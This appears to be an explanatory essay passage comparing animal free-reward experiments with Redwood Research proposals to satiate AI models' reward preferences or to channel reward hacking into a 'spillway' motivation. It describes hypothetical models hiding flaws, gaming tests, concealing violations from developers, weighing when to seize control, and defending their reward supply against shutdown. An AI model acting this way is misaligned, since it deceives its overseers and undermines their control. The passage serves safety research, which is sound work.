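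These results don't cover constant reward, but Shao and colleagues also tried a reward that was always zero, and the model did not change. The same must happen under GRPO when the reward is always at its maximum, because no answer can then do better than the group's average. A model in training would keep whatever behavior it had when the reward became constant, unless something else, such as a separate penalty for long answers, continued to change it. Animals, by contrast, usually slow down.

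### Satisfying a model's desire for reward

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes fixing reward on purpose. It concerns models that have developed a preference for high scores or something else that is easy to provide. Such a model may cheat to satisfy that preference, for example by hiding flaws in its work. Under the proposal, the model would get nearly all of the reward it prefers, whatever the quality of its work, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers' control. It could also earn a small bonus for good work.

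Redwood Research compares the desire for reward to hunger. Hunger may lead people to steal, but people who get hungry can still behave decently when they are well fed. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls its food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when food has spilled nearby. Similarly, the desire for reward may be useful when developers can check a model's work and harmful when they can't. A satisfied model would have less to gain from taking control and might be more willing to admit what it wanted. Its other motives, such as a wish to be helpful, would also have more influence on its behavior.

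This applies the competition account of free reward, as Lomas's treatment did with snacks and praise. But it works only if the remaining motives are good. Redwood Research notes that if a model also wanted power, satisfying its harmless desires could leave the desire for power to drive its behavior.

The main practical worry is that the model might put in less effort. Suppose doing a task well used to raise its reward from 0 to 1, and the extra work carried a penalty of 0.02. If the model now gets 0.99 in any case and good work adds only 0.01, the penalty is larger than the gain. Green, Kagel and Battalio's pigeons pecked less after a similar change. A model with no penalty for work would still gain by doing the task well.

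Redwood Research argues that a satisfied model that became lazy would also be less dangerous, because a model that pursued reward ruthlessly would still work for the bonus. This does not follow if the model weighs reward against effort, since it might then neglect its work when the bonus is only 0.01 and still go to great lengths for a larger reward. Redwood Research suggests retraining lazy models, but warns that this could cause a kind of "hedonic adaptation", after which rewards that are easy to provide would no longer satisfy them.

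Some cheating may not come from a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a later proposal, discusses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. A model might learn to end a program early whenever its code fails a test, because this once produced a passing grade. If it now does this automatically, much as an animal acts out of habit, promising it a perfect score will make no difference.

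Under the proposal, developers would give the model a single desire to score well on the current task, before the stage of training in which it might learn to cheat. Training would then strengthen this desire instead of separate reflexes or more dangerous aims. When the model was in use, developers would tell it that any harmless action would get the maximum score, which should make it indifferent to its score. Its behavior would then depend on its other motives, and Redwood Research acknowledges that it might lose the drive to think hard or keep trying after a failure. The proposal includes plans for experiments but no results.

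Neither proposal makes reward completely unconditional, because the model would lose it if caught misbehaving. The reward hardly depends on how well the model works, but it does depend on the model avoiding certain actions. Imam and Lattal's pigeons usually pecked less when extra food required a pause in pecking than when it came regardless, so withholding reward for misbehavior could discourage it more than unconditional reward would.

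The strength of the link between good behavior and reward depends on how often developers catch misbehavior. If a model always gets the reward when it behaves well and developers catch 90 percent of violations, avoiding violations raises its chance of reward by 90 percentage points. If they catch only 10 percent, the difference is 10 points. A pigeon could not hide a peck from the equipment, but a capable model might hide what it had done, and punishing only the violations that developers notice could teach it to hide them better.

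The model also has to believe the developers' promise to pay, whereas a rat can learn from the pellets alone. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that is indifferent between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of the best easily provided reward. If it is only 80 percent sure that the developers will pay, it may prefer to seize control when its chance of success exceeds about 79 percent (0.99 × 0.8).

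### Agents that could protect their reward

In all the experiments on free reward, the animals had no way to protect their food supply. A rat could press a lever, eat or do something else, but it could not lock the feeder open or keep the experimenter out of the room. The rats' slower pressing is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent with fixed reward would try to keep it.

An artificial agent whose reward is fixed could still have a strong reason to protect that reward. Suppose it gets the maximum reward at every step, but there is a 1 percent chance at each step that someone will switch the reward off for good. It can expect about 100 more rewards. If it could reduce that chance to 0.1 percent, it could expect about 1,000. An agent that adds up future rewards would therefore benefit from making the supply more secure. It might stop doing the task it was built for and become very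 active in preventing interference.

Whether a real agent would do this depends on its goals and abilities. Tomasik expects simple wireheaded agents to get stuck and accomplish little, but thinks that agents with more sophisticated goals and knowledge of the world might seize resources. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent trained with a reward button might or might not want to take the button from its owners, since training could teach it to want other things. An agent that cared only about its score on the current task would have little reason to secure rewards beyond that task, so Redwood Research wants to limit an agent's desire for a high score to the current task.

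Contrafreeloading is the closest behavior in the animal experiments to defending a reward supply, because it shows that well-fed animals sometimes keep investigating other sources of food. But an animal that looks for other food is not defending the supply it has. An experimenter could test for defense by giving rats free pellets, occasionally signaling that the supply was about to end, and providing a lever that kept it going. The rats might stop pressing the lever that used to earn food but still work hard at the lever that protected the supply.
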